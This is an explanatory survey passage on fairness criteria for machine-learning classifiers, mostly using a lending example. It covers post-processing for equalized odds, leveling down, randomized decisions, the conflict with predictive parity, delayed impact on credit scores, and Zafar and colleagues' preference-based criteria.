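Woodworth and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model with a fairness method until the gap fell below a set level and then applied post-processing. The combination usually performed better than one method alone but worse than the other. The extension in Jiang and Dobriban's *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) looks more promising. It uses the same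 geometry of ROC curves to approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, while changing few of the original decisions.

### When the adjustment backfires

A proof that assumes known error rates doesn't guarantee that the adjustment will work when a lender has to estimate them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a popular post-processing tool to models for lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. The tool reduced the equalized-odds gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset and widened it in the other six. For one model of law school graduates, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.01. In agricultural lending, where the gap was already small, it rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

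Part of the trouble was that the tool set its thresholds using the same records that had trained the model. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds that look right on them work badly for new people. For a model of student grades, the original procedure raised the gap in approval rates from 0.24 to 0.36. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data instead, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.01.

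Tiny groups distort the measurement of fairness. The test data on criminal defendants included seven Asian people and one Native American, and one model's equalized-odds gap was 1.0, the largest possible. Without the tiny groups, the gap was 0.3. Woodworth and colleagues had pointed out the underlying problem: if a sample contains two good borrowers from one group and three from another, the only true positive rates the two groups can share are 0 and 1.

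### Leveling down

The equality-of-opportunity fix with the smallest loss in the running example is a case of leveling down. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain that this happens easily because changing thresholds can't make a score more informative. If the score predicts less well for one group, the only way to equalize both error rates exactly is to make decisions about the other group worse.

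Withholding a benefit from one group can help another only if the benefit is scarce. If a company has a fixed number of job interviews, a place it withholds from one group can go to someone in another. But withholding a treatment that isn't scarce from patients in group 0 who need it does nothing for patients in group 1. Loans are closer to the medical case, since a lender can usually make as many good loans as it finds.

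Equality of opportunity can make it unprofitable to lend to anyone. Suppose the lender in the example has only its yes-or-no classifier and loses money unless at least 82% of borrowers repay. With no fairness rule, it would lend to the applicants the classifier approves in group 0, 86% of whom repay, and refuse everyone in group 1, where only 68% of those the classifier approves repay. Under equality of opportunity, it must approve the same share of applicants who would repay in both groups. At best, 79% of its borrowers would then repay, so its most profitable choice is to lend to nobody.

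Real loan data shows a similar effect. One of Narla's models predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. After the adjustment the rates were almost equal, but they had risen from less than 4% to about 40% in every income band, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would treat poor borrowers much more harshly than before. The fairness constraint isn't the only cause, because the tool also gave more weight to catching defaulters than the original model did.

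*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found leveling down in a system already in use. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in who sees certain ads. Experiments with real ads showed that Meta's system reduced these differences by the settlement's measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures included nothing to prevent this.

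*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers do not collect the evidence needed to justify leveling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a floor for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement, so that nobody can achieve equality by leveling down. In the running example, this would rule out the solution with the fewest wrong decisions. The lender would have to raise group 1's true positive rate to 0.8, which results in 71 wrong decisions with the crude classifier and 44 with the finer score. The floor makes a better score much more valuable to the lender, so it also strengthens the incentive Hardt and colleagues wanted to create.

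### Refusing people at random

Equalized odds raises a further problem, because the lender may at random approve one applicant and refuse another from the same group with the same file. Weerts and colleagues object that people expect a serious decision to rest on reasons the decision maker can state and to treat identical cases identically. They also object that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a random result. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, add that randomizing wastes information the lender already has, and that the people who lose out are chosen by chance and are not necessarily those the lender was least certain about.

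One reply is that the method leaves only borderline cases to chance, since an applicant above the upper threshold always gets the loan. Weerts and colleagues object that a poorly calibrated score may put people in the middle who are not borderline, and that nothing limits the distance between the two thresholds. The running example has no middle, so all 56 approved applicants in group 0 face the same chance of losing their loans, however strong their files.

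Another reply is that ordinary decisions are less principled than they look. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that many classifier decisions on common research datasets are effectively arbitrary, which weakens the objection that randomization would spoil a consistent process. But the paper treats this arbitrariness as a kind of unfairness, so its finding is a poor reason to add more through randomization.

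A stronger defense starts from the lender's uncertainty about who deserves the loan. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that when people compete for something scarce and the information about their claims is uncertain, a lottery respects those claims better than always favoring the highest score. Someone with a slightly lower score may have just as good a claim, and a lottery gives them a chance. This argument doesn't carry over easily to post-processing, because a fair lottery gives people with equal claims equal chances, while the equality-of-opportunity fix above enters only people in group 0, and does so because of their group.

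*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) goes further and argues that an imperfect procedure can be fair to every group only if it is random. If a fixed rule sometimes convicts innocent defendants, some set of facts determines which ones. Innocent people for whom those facts hold are always convicted and the rest always go free, so these two groups have unequal chances. The logic is sound, but it applies to every group that anyone could define, including groups whose members have nothing in common except that the rule misjudges them. A lender that wants equal error rates across race or sex doesn't have to meet such a demanding standard.

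The lender can also avoid most of the randomness. Equality of opportunity can be met without any if the score is fine-grained enough. For equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt give an example where no randomness is needed if the groups' error rates are allowed to differ by up to five percentage points. Requiring exact equality is hard to justify anyway, because the lender only has estimates of the rates.

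Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are hard to classify. A lender could decide easy cases after a few questions and ask for more documents when it is unsure. In experiments on four datasets, including one of 70,305 Mexican households, this approach equalized error rates without randomizing and made fewer errors than randomized methods that collected the same total amount of information. One drawback is that people in the group that is harder to predict will more often have to hand over additional private information.

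## Where equality of opportunity fails

The objections so far concern what a lender must do and pay to satisfy equality of opportunity or equalized odds. Other critics doubt that these criteria measure fairness at all, or that people benefit when a lender satisfies them.

### Identical statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues identified a limitation of their own criteria, which use only the joint distribution of score, outcome and group. They proved that this distribution can be identical for two lenders even if one seems to discriminate and the other does not. In their example, half the applicants are in group A = 1 and half in group A = −1. The outcome is Y = 1 for people who would repay and Y = −1 for people who would default.

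Suppose one lender works in a world where repayment depends on group:

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay))

In group 1, 88% of applicants would repay, compared with 12% in group −1. The lender sees each applicant's financial record, F = Y + noise, where the noise follows a standard normal distribution. It also sees something that reveals the applicant's group, such as the languages spoken at home. Its most accurate score is R* = A + F, so two applicants with the same financial record get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups, which looks like profiling.

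Another lender works in a world where group affects wealth, W, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying:

Pr(Y = y | W = w) = 1/(1 + e^(−2wy))

Its most accurate score is R* = W, which does not seem directly discriminatory. Wealth in group 1 follows a mixture of two bell curves, one centered at 2 with 88% of the people and one centered at 0 with the other 12%. The distribution for group −1 is the mirror image.

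The profiling lender's scores have the same distribution. In group 1, A + Y is 2 for the 88% who would repay and 0 for the 12% who would default, and the noise spreads each of these values into a bell curve. The chance of repaying at a given score is also the same. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an applicant of the profiling lender has outcome y is proportional to e^(ay) × e^(fy) = e^(y(a + f)), so it depends only on the score a + f and follows the same formula as for wealth. Since both lenders have the same score distribution in each group and the same repayment rate at each score, any oblivious test gives the same result for both.

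To satisfy equalized odds, both lenders must subtract A from the score. The profiling lender then relies on the financial record alone, which seems right. The other lender, however, must treat people with the same wealth differently. Two applicants with wealth 0 each have a 50% chance of repaying, but the corrected score is −1 for the one from group 1 and +1 for the one from group −1. A lender that collected all the features still could not tell which world it was in, because it would learn only that wealth equals group plus financial record, which either causal story could produce.

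Hardt and colleagues defend the correction even for the lender that uses wealth. They point out that the score correlates more strongly with group than repayment does (the correlations work out to 0.83 and 0.76 in their construction). The lender's uncertainty about who will repay causes the difference, and the correction makes the lender bear that uncertainty. This reply is convincing if wealth stands in for facts the lender could learn with more effort. If wealth is all there is to know, the lender can't reduce its uncertainty, and the correction just favors one of two equally risky applicants.

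Switching to a different oblivious criterion does not help. One such criterion requires that people with the same score be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Both original scores meet this requirement, so the profiling lender would also pass.

### Biased and missing outcomes

Both criteria also depend on the recorded outcomes. In an earlier hypothetical example, debt collectors give late payers in group 0 more time, so the records understate repayment in group 1. Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that imposing equality of opportunity can sometimes correct such bias.

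In a simple example, each group has 60 people with strong files, who would repay, and 40 with weak files, who would default. The records are correct for group 0, but in group 1 they show only a random 20 of the 60 people with strong files as having repaid. A learning algorithm that minimizes errors on these records approves the people with strong files in group 0 and refuses everyone in group 1, because two thirds of those with strong files there are recorded as having defaulted.

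Equality of opportunity rules this out because the true positive rates would be 100% and 0%. According to the records, the algorithm would make 80 errors by refusing everyone in both groups, but only 40 by approving the strong files in both. It therefore approves the strong files, and its decisions are right for all 200 people.

The correction works here under three conditions:

- The most accurate classifier must itself satisfy equality of opportunity when the outcomes are right.
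- The recording errors must hit good borrowers in group 1 at random. The 20 recorded repayers are then a fair sample of the 60, so the true positive rate measured on them is correct. If the collectors were harsh only in certain neighborhoods, the recorded repayers would come from the others.
- The bias must not dominate the data. If r is group 1's share of the applicants and ν is the share of its good borrowers whom the records show as defaulters, approving the strong files beats refusing everyone only if rν is below 1/2. With ν at 2/3, the correction fails once group 1 makes up three quarters of the applicants.

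Blum and Stangl worked with a simplified distribution that also allowed random noise in the outcomes and good borrowers missing from the data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends their result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier in the family to be fair and robust, and the amount of bias to satisfy certain simple conditions.

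Equalized odds does not share this advantage. In the small case, the correct classifier approves 40 of the 80 people recorded as defaulters in group 1 and none of the 40 in group 0. Its false positive rates would appear to be 50% and 0%, so equalized odds would forbid it. A lender that suspects its records understate one group's successes therefore has a reason to prefer equality of opportunity, the weaker criterion. But it is hard to know that the errors are random, since a manager who underrates women, for example, may underrate mothers most.

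Missing outcomes are often a bigger problem than wrong ones. A real lender learns whether people repay only if it approved them. In the running example, it would know of 48 repayers in group 0 and 15 in group 1, all of them approved. It would therefore calculate a true positive rate of 100% for both groups and find no violation, although the real rates are 80% and 50%. Judges have the same problem, because they never learn whether a person they detained would have reoffended.

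The lender could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but in group 1 only 15 of those 78 people would repay, so most of the test loans would go bad. It could also use outside records, as Hardt and colleagues' credit study did. The study counted defaults on any account, which gives outcomes even for people a particular lender turned down. But such records leave out people who cannot get credit anywhere, and a fairness test may matter most for them.

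### The conflict with predictive parity

Precision is one rate the lender can calculate from its own loans, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, write precision in terms of the base rate π and the two error rates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Dividing the share of approved people who repay by the share who default gives a simpler form:

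precision/(1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR/FPR is the same in every group, so if the base rates differ, precision must differ too. In the running example, the best equalized-odds solution has a true positive rate of 16/31 and a false positive rate of 4/31, a ratio of 4. Group 0 has 1.5 good borrowers for each defaulter, so the lender gets six repaid loans for each default, a precision of 0.86. Group 1 has 3/7 of a good borrower for each defaulter, which gives a precision of 0.63.

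The lender could satisfy both criteria if it approved no defaulters, since precision would then be 1 in both groups. Apart from such extreme cases, it can satisfy both only if the groups have equal base rates. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved this conflict for yes-or-no predictions, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores.

Equality of opportunity alone does not conflict with predictive parity in this way, because it allows false positive rates to differ. If the lender approved 24 good borrowers and 4 defaulters in group 1, that group would have the same true positive rate (0.8) and precision (0.86) as group 0. But its false positive rate would have to be 2/7 of group 0's, so the lender would need to identify defaulters in group 1 much better than it can now.

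The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, prompted the proofs. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, explain that the program's design satisfied predictive parity. But ProPublica objected to its higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and found that it more often wrongly labeled white defendants low-risk. Both sides could be right, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

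The theorem leaves open which criterion to give up. Predictive parity matters to a judge who wants a high-risk label to mean the same thing for every defendant, while equal error rates matter to a defendant who will not reoffend. ProPublica's side mostly won the public debate. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls that the academic debate over whether unequal error rates matter did little to change how people saw the disparities. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed a bill to require equal error rates in pretrial risk tools. The bill, which did not pass, would in practice have forbidden predictive parity where base rates differ.

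### Changing the base rates

The impossibility proofs treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty's way out is to change them. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, at a private cost c. A favorable decision is worth r to the person, and Penn and Patty call r the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favorable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so people comply if

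c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The institution first equalizes the error rates by post-processing. It then sets different stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. Because the groups now have equal base rates and equal error rates, they also have equal precision.

In one of their examples, the costs of complying follow a bell curve centered at 0 in group X and at 1 in group Y, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without any incentive, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y comply. Raising the stakes for group Y alone to 1/(TPR − FPR) brings it up to 50%. With the error rates from the running example, that would make a favorable decision worth about 2.6 units of cost to people in group Y and nothing to people in group X. (The zero is only for simplicity. Any positive stakes for group X would work with suitably higher stakes for group Y.)

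If complying is uniformly harder for one group, equal compliance requires different stakes. Otherwise equal stakes can work, but sometimes only by lowering compliance. If group X's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, the same reward can raise compliance to 84% in both groups. If group Y's costs are also centered at −1 instead of 1, the only equal stakes that work are negative. These punish compliance and lower it to 16% in both groups, which is another form of leveling down.

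Penn and Patty do not claim that different stakes are the right remedy. They note that governments already attach different consequences to the same decision, for example by setting fines that rise with income. But a smaller fine for one race would be much harder to defend than a smaller fine for the poor. The model assumes that people can respond to the incentive before the decision, so it does not apply to past crimes or medical diagnoses. It fits loans only partly. People may improve their finances to qualify for a better loan, but many defaults follow a layoff or illness that no incentive would have prevented.

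### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are a poor goal even when a decision maker could achieve them. One of their examples is diabetes screening, where a clinic can test as many people as it likes. Suppose testing is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 10% chance of having the disease, and the clinic tests exactly those people.

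| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at 20% risk, tested | 50 | 20 |
| People at 5% risk, not tested | 50 | 80 |
| Share of people with diabetes who get the test | 10/12.5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Share of healthy people who get the test | 40/87.5 = 46% | 16/92 = 17% |

The clinic applies one threshold to everyone and does what is best for each patient given what it knows. This policy still violates both equality of opportunity and equalized odds, because a group's error rates depend on how risk is spread across the whole group. To equalize the true positive rates, the clinic would have to test another 48 low-risk people in group 1, for whom the test is not worthwhile, or skip about 19 high-risk people in group 0, for whom it is.

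Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for natural sets of goals, common fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some available alternative. They recommend choosing policies by their consequences instead.

A group's error rates can also change without any change in how its existing members are treated. The lender in the running example approves 15 of 30 good borrowers in group 1. If 45 wealthy people from that group also applied, all certain to repay, the lender would approve them and the group's true positive rate would rise from 50% to 60/75, or 80%. The gap with group 0 would disappear, although the 15 good borrowers the lender refused would still have no loans.

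The philosopher Brian Hedden made the most general version of this argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Suppose everyone in the first room has a 60% coin, while the second room has 60 people with 80% coins and 40 people with 30% coins. On average, 60% of the coins in each room land heads. The program predicts heads for everyone in the first room, so its true and false positive rates there are both 100%. In the second room they are 80% and 30%. Precision is 60% in the first room and 80% in the second. Yet the program uses all the relevant information in the same way for everyone, and it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly.

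The philosopher Robert Long similarly argued in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates do not measure any aspect of fairness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the comparison in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about people, while fairness concerns how we treat them. The balance of false positives and false negatives bears on treatment because it can indicate how a decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake for each group. On her view, a difference in this balance between groups suggests unfairness but does not prove it.

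The suggestion can be misleading, as the clinic example shows. For every person with diabetes it misses, the clinic tests 16 healthy people in group 0 but only 4 in group 1, even though it applies the same weights to these two mistakes for everyone.

Still, Hedden's coins are labelled with their true chances, whereas a clinic has to estimate people's risks from its records. The 80 low-risk people in group 1 may all seem to have a 5% risk because the clinic has poor records for them. Better records might show that 20 of them have a 17% risk and the other 60 a 1% risk. The clinic would then test those 20 as well, and would reach more than 90% of the people with diabetes in group 1, up from 50%. In this case, the gap in error rates would be a sign of poor records, which the clinic could fix.

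So Hedden's argument defeats the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but not Hellman's more modest claim that they are evidence of unfairness. Hardt now seems to agree with Hellman. According to Narayanan, the textbook he and Hardt wrote with Solon Barocas calls error rate parity meaningful but says that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and that nobody should impose them as constraints. The 2016 paper explained how to impose them. Another defense of equal error rates is based on envy-freeness, the idea that nobody should prefer what another person received.

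### When a loan does harm

Hardt also helped to show that equality of opportunity can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80% to avoid losing money on average. A rule that makes the bank lend somewhat more helps people between these two figures, but a rule that makes it lend much more does harm because it also gives loans to people whose expected scores fall as a result.

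With the same numbers, the original classifier in the running example raises the average score in group 1 by 0.75 points, since 15 people repay and 7 default. The attractive fix from the previous section, which accepts 20 more people in group 1 (9 of whom would repay), lowers that group's average score by 9 points. Reaching the same true positive rate with the crude classifier would lower it by about 49 points.

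Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The risk of lowering it is greatest when the group is small. A bank then keeps the larger group's approval rate high to protect the profits it makes there, and lends too freely to the small group to match that rate.

The criterion can also make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group. This happens when the bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its good borrowers, which is possible if creditworthiness varies widely within the disadvantaged group. By contrast, a bank that maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than borrowers need for their scores to rise on average.

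The simulation used the same credit data as Hardt and colleagues' study, limited to Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. Equality of opportunity did not, and its effect on them was similar to profit maximization's. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was so cautious that no rule caused a decline. Equality of opportunity can therefore lower a group's average score in theory, but it did not in this simulation, the only realistic case examined.

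The case for fairness criteria is stronger when the bank's scores underestimate one group. The bank then lends that group too little, so a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bank could directly maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. To do this, the bank would need to predict how loans affect people's lives, which is much harder than counting approvals. The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are modeling assumptions, and the size of any harm depends on them.

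### Fair lenders in an unfair market

A borrower refused by one lender can try another. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, ask whether creditworthy borrowers in both groups have the same chance of getting at least one offer. They find that these chances can differ even if every lender satisfies equality of opportunity.

Suppose two lenders each refuse 20% of good borrowers in both groups. In group 0 they use their own models, which make unrelated mistakes, so only 4% of good borrowers hear no from both. Neither lender has enough data on group 1, so both buy the same model from another company. It makes the same mistakes for both of them, and 20% of good borrowers in group 1 end up without a loan. In general, the gap between the groups is

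σ₁ × σ₂ × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the two lenders' decisions about good borrowers in each group. If a lender refuses a share β of good borrowers, its σ is √(β(1 − β)). Here the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points. The same gap arises if the lenders make unrelated mistakes but both serve everyone in group 0, while each person in group 1 can apply to only one of them.

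Making each lender fairer can even make the market less fair. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, one lender serves only group 1 and makes no mistakes, so every good borrower in that group gets a loan. Another lender serves both groups. It makes no mistakes about group 0 but refuses some good borrowers in group 1. If it achieves equality of opportunity by refusing good borrowers in group 0 at the same rate, those borrowers lose loans they cannot get anywhere else.

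To see how often this happens, they trained pairs of simple classifiers on data from about 890,000 loans made through the company Lending Club. The data did not include race or sex, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. They then adjusted each classifier toward equality of opportunity. With 300 training examples, the gap in the simulated market grew in more than three quarters of runs where both lenders competed for the same borrowers. With 100,000 examples, it grew in 16% to 30% of such runs.

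These figures measure how often the gap grew but not by how much. In a run that Gradwohl and colleagues describe in detail, the gap rose from 0.02% to 0.44%, which few borrowers would notice. The formula is more worrying than the experiments because it shows that a large gap can arise when many lenders buy the same model for one group. A regulator that checks lenders one at a time would miss that gap.

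### From the algorithm to the institution

Narayanan draws a broader conclusion from cases where an algorithm's statistics don't reflect its outcomes. He argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the officials who use the algorithm and the rules they follow. He thinks the algorithm's statistical properties are only tenuously connected to what happens to people.

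One of his examples is bail in Kentucky, where introducing a risk tool helped white defendants more than Black defendants. According to the research he cites, this happened because of how judges responded to the tool, not because of any greater racial bias in the tool. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they started using it, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed their practice less. Equalizing the tool's error rates would not have addressed that difference.

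He also thinks that comparing groups distracts from harms that affect everyone. Some employers use software to score job applicants' recorded video interviews. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind an applicant, one such program gave the same video a much higher score. Software that scored applicants at random would satisfy equalized odds, but they would still have to perform for a machine whose scores have nothing to do with their ability to do the job.

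Similarly, he asks whether COMPAS would have been just if its error rates had been equal. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed may be wrong whatever their race. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

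Narayanan would put more effort into explanations, appeals and reforming institutions. He also argues that no definition of fairness can settle how far a company should go to make up for past injustice, and that this question belongs to democratic politics. He does credit the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to abandon a gender-biased résumé-screening program.

His argument is strongest where people interpret an algorithm's output, as judges do, or where the algorithm does not work. It is weaker for a lender whose software makes the final decision. A true positive rate of 50% then means that half of the good borrowers who applied did not get the loan, which is already an outcome they care about. But we cannot tell from the rate whether they found a loan elsewhere.

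## Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Zafar and colleagues start from the observation that parity can cause leveling down by ruling out decisions that are more accurate and that every group would prefer. Their two criteria are based on each group's preferences and adapt ideas from economics.

### Envy and bargaining

Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If vᵢ(X) is the value that person i places on a share X, and Xᵢ is the share that person receives, the condition is

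vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ)

for every two people i and j. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a cake. Alice thinks her piece contains 70% of the cake's value, and Bob thinks his contains 60%, because they like different parts of it. Neither would swap, so the division is envy-free, even though Alice is happier with her piece than Bob is with his.

The other idea comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 analyzed how two people might share the gains from cooperating. If they can't agree on a split, each gets a fallback payoff, and the pair of fallback payoffs is the disagreement point. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, but otherwise one gets $20 and the other $10. Neither has a reason to accept less than the fallback, but that still leaves many possible deals. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Here that means splitting equally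 the $70 that remains after the fallbacks, so they end up with $55 and $45.

### The two criteria

Let θ be a decision rule and B_a(θ) the benefit that group a gets from it. Zafar and colleagues define this benefit as either the group's approval rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), or its true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1). They assume that a group as a whole prefers whichever rule gives it the higher benefit, even if some of its members would do worse under that rule.

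Preferred treatment is envy-freeness between groups. It matters when the decision maker uses group-conditional classifiers, which means a separate rule θ_a for each group a. It requires

B_a(θ_a) ≥ B_a(θ_b)

for every two groups a and b. In other words, no group could get more favorable decisions if all its members presented themselves as members of another group.

Preferred impact uses the disagreement point. Let θ′ be a rule with impact parity, so that every group gets the same benefit from it. Another rule θ offers preferred impact over θ′ if

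B_a(θ) ≥ B_a(θ′)

for every group a. The parity rule is the fallback, and no group may end up below it.

Zafar and colleagues take this floor from Nash but not his method for sharing the surplus. Among the rules that respect the floor, they choose the most accurate one, so one group may get nearly all the gains. In the $100 example, they would allow a deal of $90 and $10. If a company has a fixed number of jobs and the parity rule fills them all, there is no surplus to share, and one group can gain only at another's expense. Preferred impact, with benefit measured as the share of each group hired, then requires the same equality as parity.

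Each criterion relaxes a form of parity:

| | Parity | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | Decisions ignore the protected attribute | No group would gain from another group's rule |
| Impact | Every group gets the same benefit | Every group gets at least its benefit under a chosen parity rule |

A classifier that ignores the protected attribute applies the same rule to everyone, so the two sides of the preferred-treatment inequality are equal and the classifier satisfies it. A classifier with impact parity likewise satisfies preferred impact when it is used as its own baseline. The most accurate classifier that satisfies a preference criterion is therefore at least as accurate as the most accurate one that satisfies the corresponding parity criterion.

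Impact parity is demographic parity if benefit is measured by the approval rate, and equality of opportunity if it is measured by the true positive rate. The survey *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) accordingly lists equality of opportunity as a parity notion concerned with impact.

### One feature for women, another for men

Zafar and colleagues illustrate the gain in accuracy with 300 men and 300 women, of whom 100 men and 200 women qualify for the favorable decision. The classifier uses two features. The first is high for the women who qualify and low for everyone else, and the second is high for the men who qualify and low for everyone else.

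| Decision rule | Men approved | Women approved | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rule for everyone | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| Same rule for everyone, with equal approval rates | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| Separate rules for men and women | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The rule in the first row uses only the first feature, so it approves every qualified woman and no men. The second rule equalizes approval rates by drawing a slanted line across the two features. It approves about 67 people in each group and rejects a third of the qualified men and two thirds of the qualified women.

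With separate rules, every decision is right. No one would get approved under the other group's rule, so neither group envies the other. Both groups also do better than the 22% they get under parity. Zafar and colleagues use the term "tragedy of impact parity" for cases where parity makes decisions worse all round.

The example makes parity look worse than it has to be. A decision maker with separate rules could approve 100 qualified people in each group, which would give equal approval rates of 33% and an accuracy of 83%. Much of the improvement over 72% therefore comes from allowing separate rules, and the rest from giving up equal approval rates.

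If the people are spread evenly over equal squares, a better rule than the 22% rule can achieve equal approval rates without using group membership, although Zafar and colleagues describe the 22% rule as the best one that does so. If both features run from −1 to 1, with 0 dividing high from low, a rule that approves people when the second feature is above −¼ minus half the first approves 35% of each group, with an accuracy of 79%. Perfect decisions would approve slightly fewer men (33%), so they would fail preferred impact relative to this rule. The men who would lose approval are unqualified ones whom the 35% rule approves by mistake.

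### The lender again

In the running example, group benefit can be measured by the true positive rate, which is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1 under the original classifier. The equality-of-opportunity fix with the fewest wrong decisions lowers group 0's rate to 0.5 by withdrawing loans from that group. If this fix is the fallback, the original classifier offers preferred impact, since group 0 does better under it and group 1 does no worse. Preferred impact therefore allows the lender to keep the original classifier, which has a 30-point gap between the groups but makes 42 wrong decisions, compared with 57 under the fix.

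The result depends on the choice of fallback. The other fix lowers group 1's cutoff on a finer score and gives both groups 0.8. The original classifier leaves group 1 much worse off than this fix does, so it fails.

The original classifier also does better than both fixes under preferred treatment. It satisfies the criterion automatically if it ignores group membership, whereas both fixes violate it. The first fix cancels loans only in group 0, so that group's benefit would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 under group 1's rule. The second fix gives group 1 a lower cutoff, so group 0 would again benefit more under group 1's rule.

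The same thing happens whenever two groups face different cutoffs on one score, unless nobody in the group with the higher cutoff has a score between the two cutoffs. Preferred treatment therefore forbids most of the adjustments that Hardt and colleagues proposed. It allows separate rules mainly when they rank people differently, as in the example with two features. Zafar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody can accuse the system of "reverse discrimination" against one group or of affirmative action for another.

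### Training a classifier to meet the criteria

Zafar and colleagues impose their criteria during training. Their basic model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of a person's features x by a weight, adds the results to get a score θᵀx, and approves the person if the score is positive. Each group has its own weights. Ideally, the training algorithm would find the most accurate weights that satisfy the inequalities above.

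The difficulty is that group benefit depends on a count of approvals. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, and then at some point it jumps by one. An algorithm that improves the weights in small steps gets no guidance from such a function. Zafar and colleagues therefore replace each approval in the count with max(0, θᵀx), which is zero for a person the classifier refuses and equals the score for a person it approves. For group 0, preferred treatment becomes

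Σ max(0, θ₀ᵀx) ≥ Σ max(0, θ₁ᵀx)

where both sums run over the members of group 0. Group 1 has a matching constraint. For preferred impact, the right-hand side uses the weights of a parity classifier trained beforehand, so it is a fixed number.

These sums change smoothly enough to work with, and they are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downward. A convex function is easy to minimize because any low point an algorithm finds is the lowest one. But the constraints require a convex function to be large, which can split the allowed weights into separate regions. For example, the requirement |w| ≥ 1 allows w ≥ 1 and w ≤ −1 but nothing in between. An algorithm that starts in one region may never find a better solution in the other.

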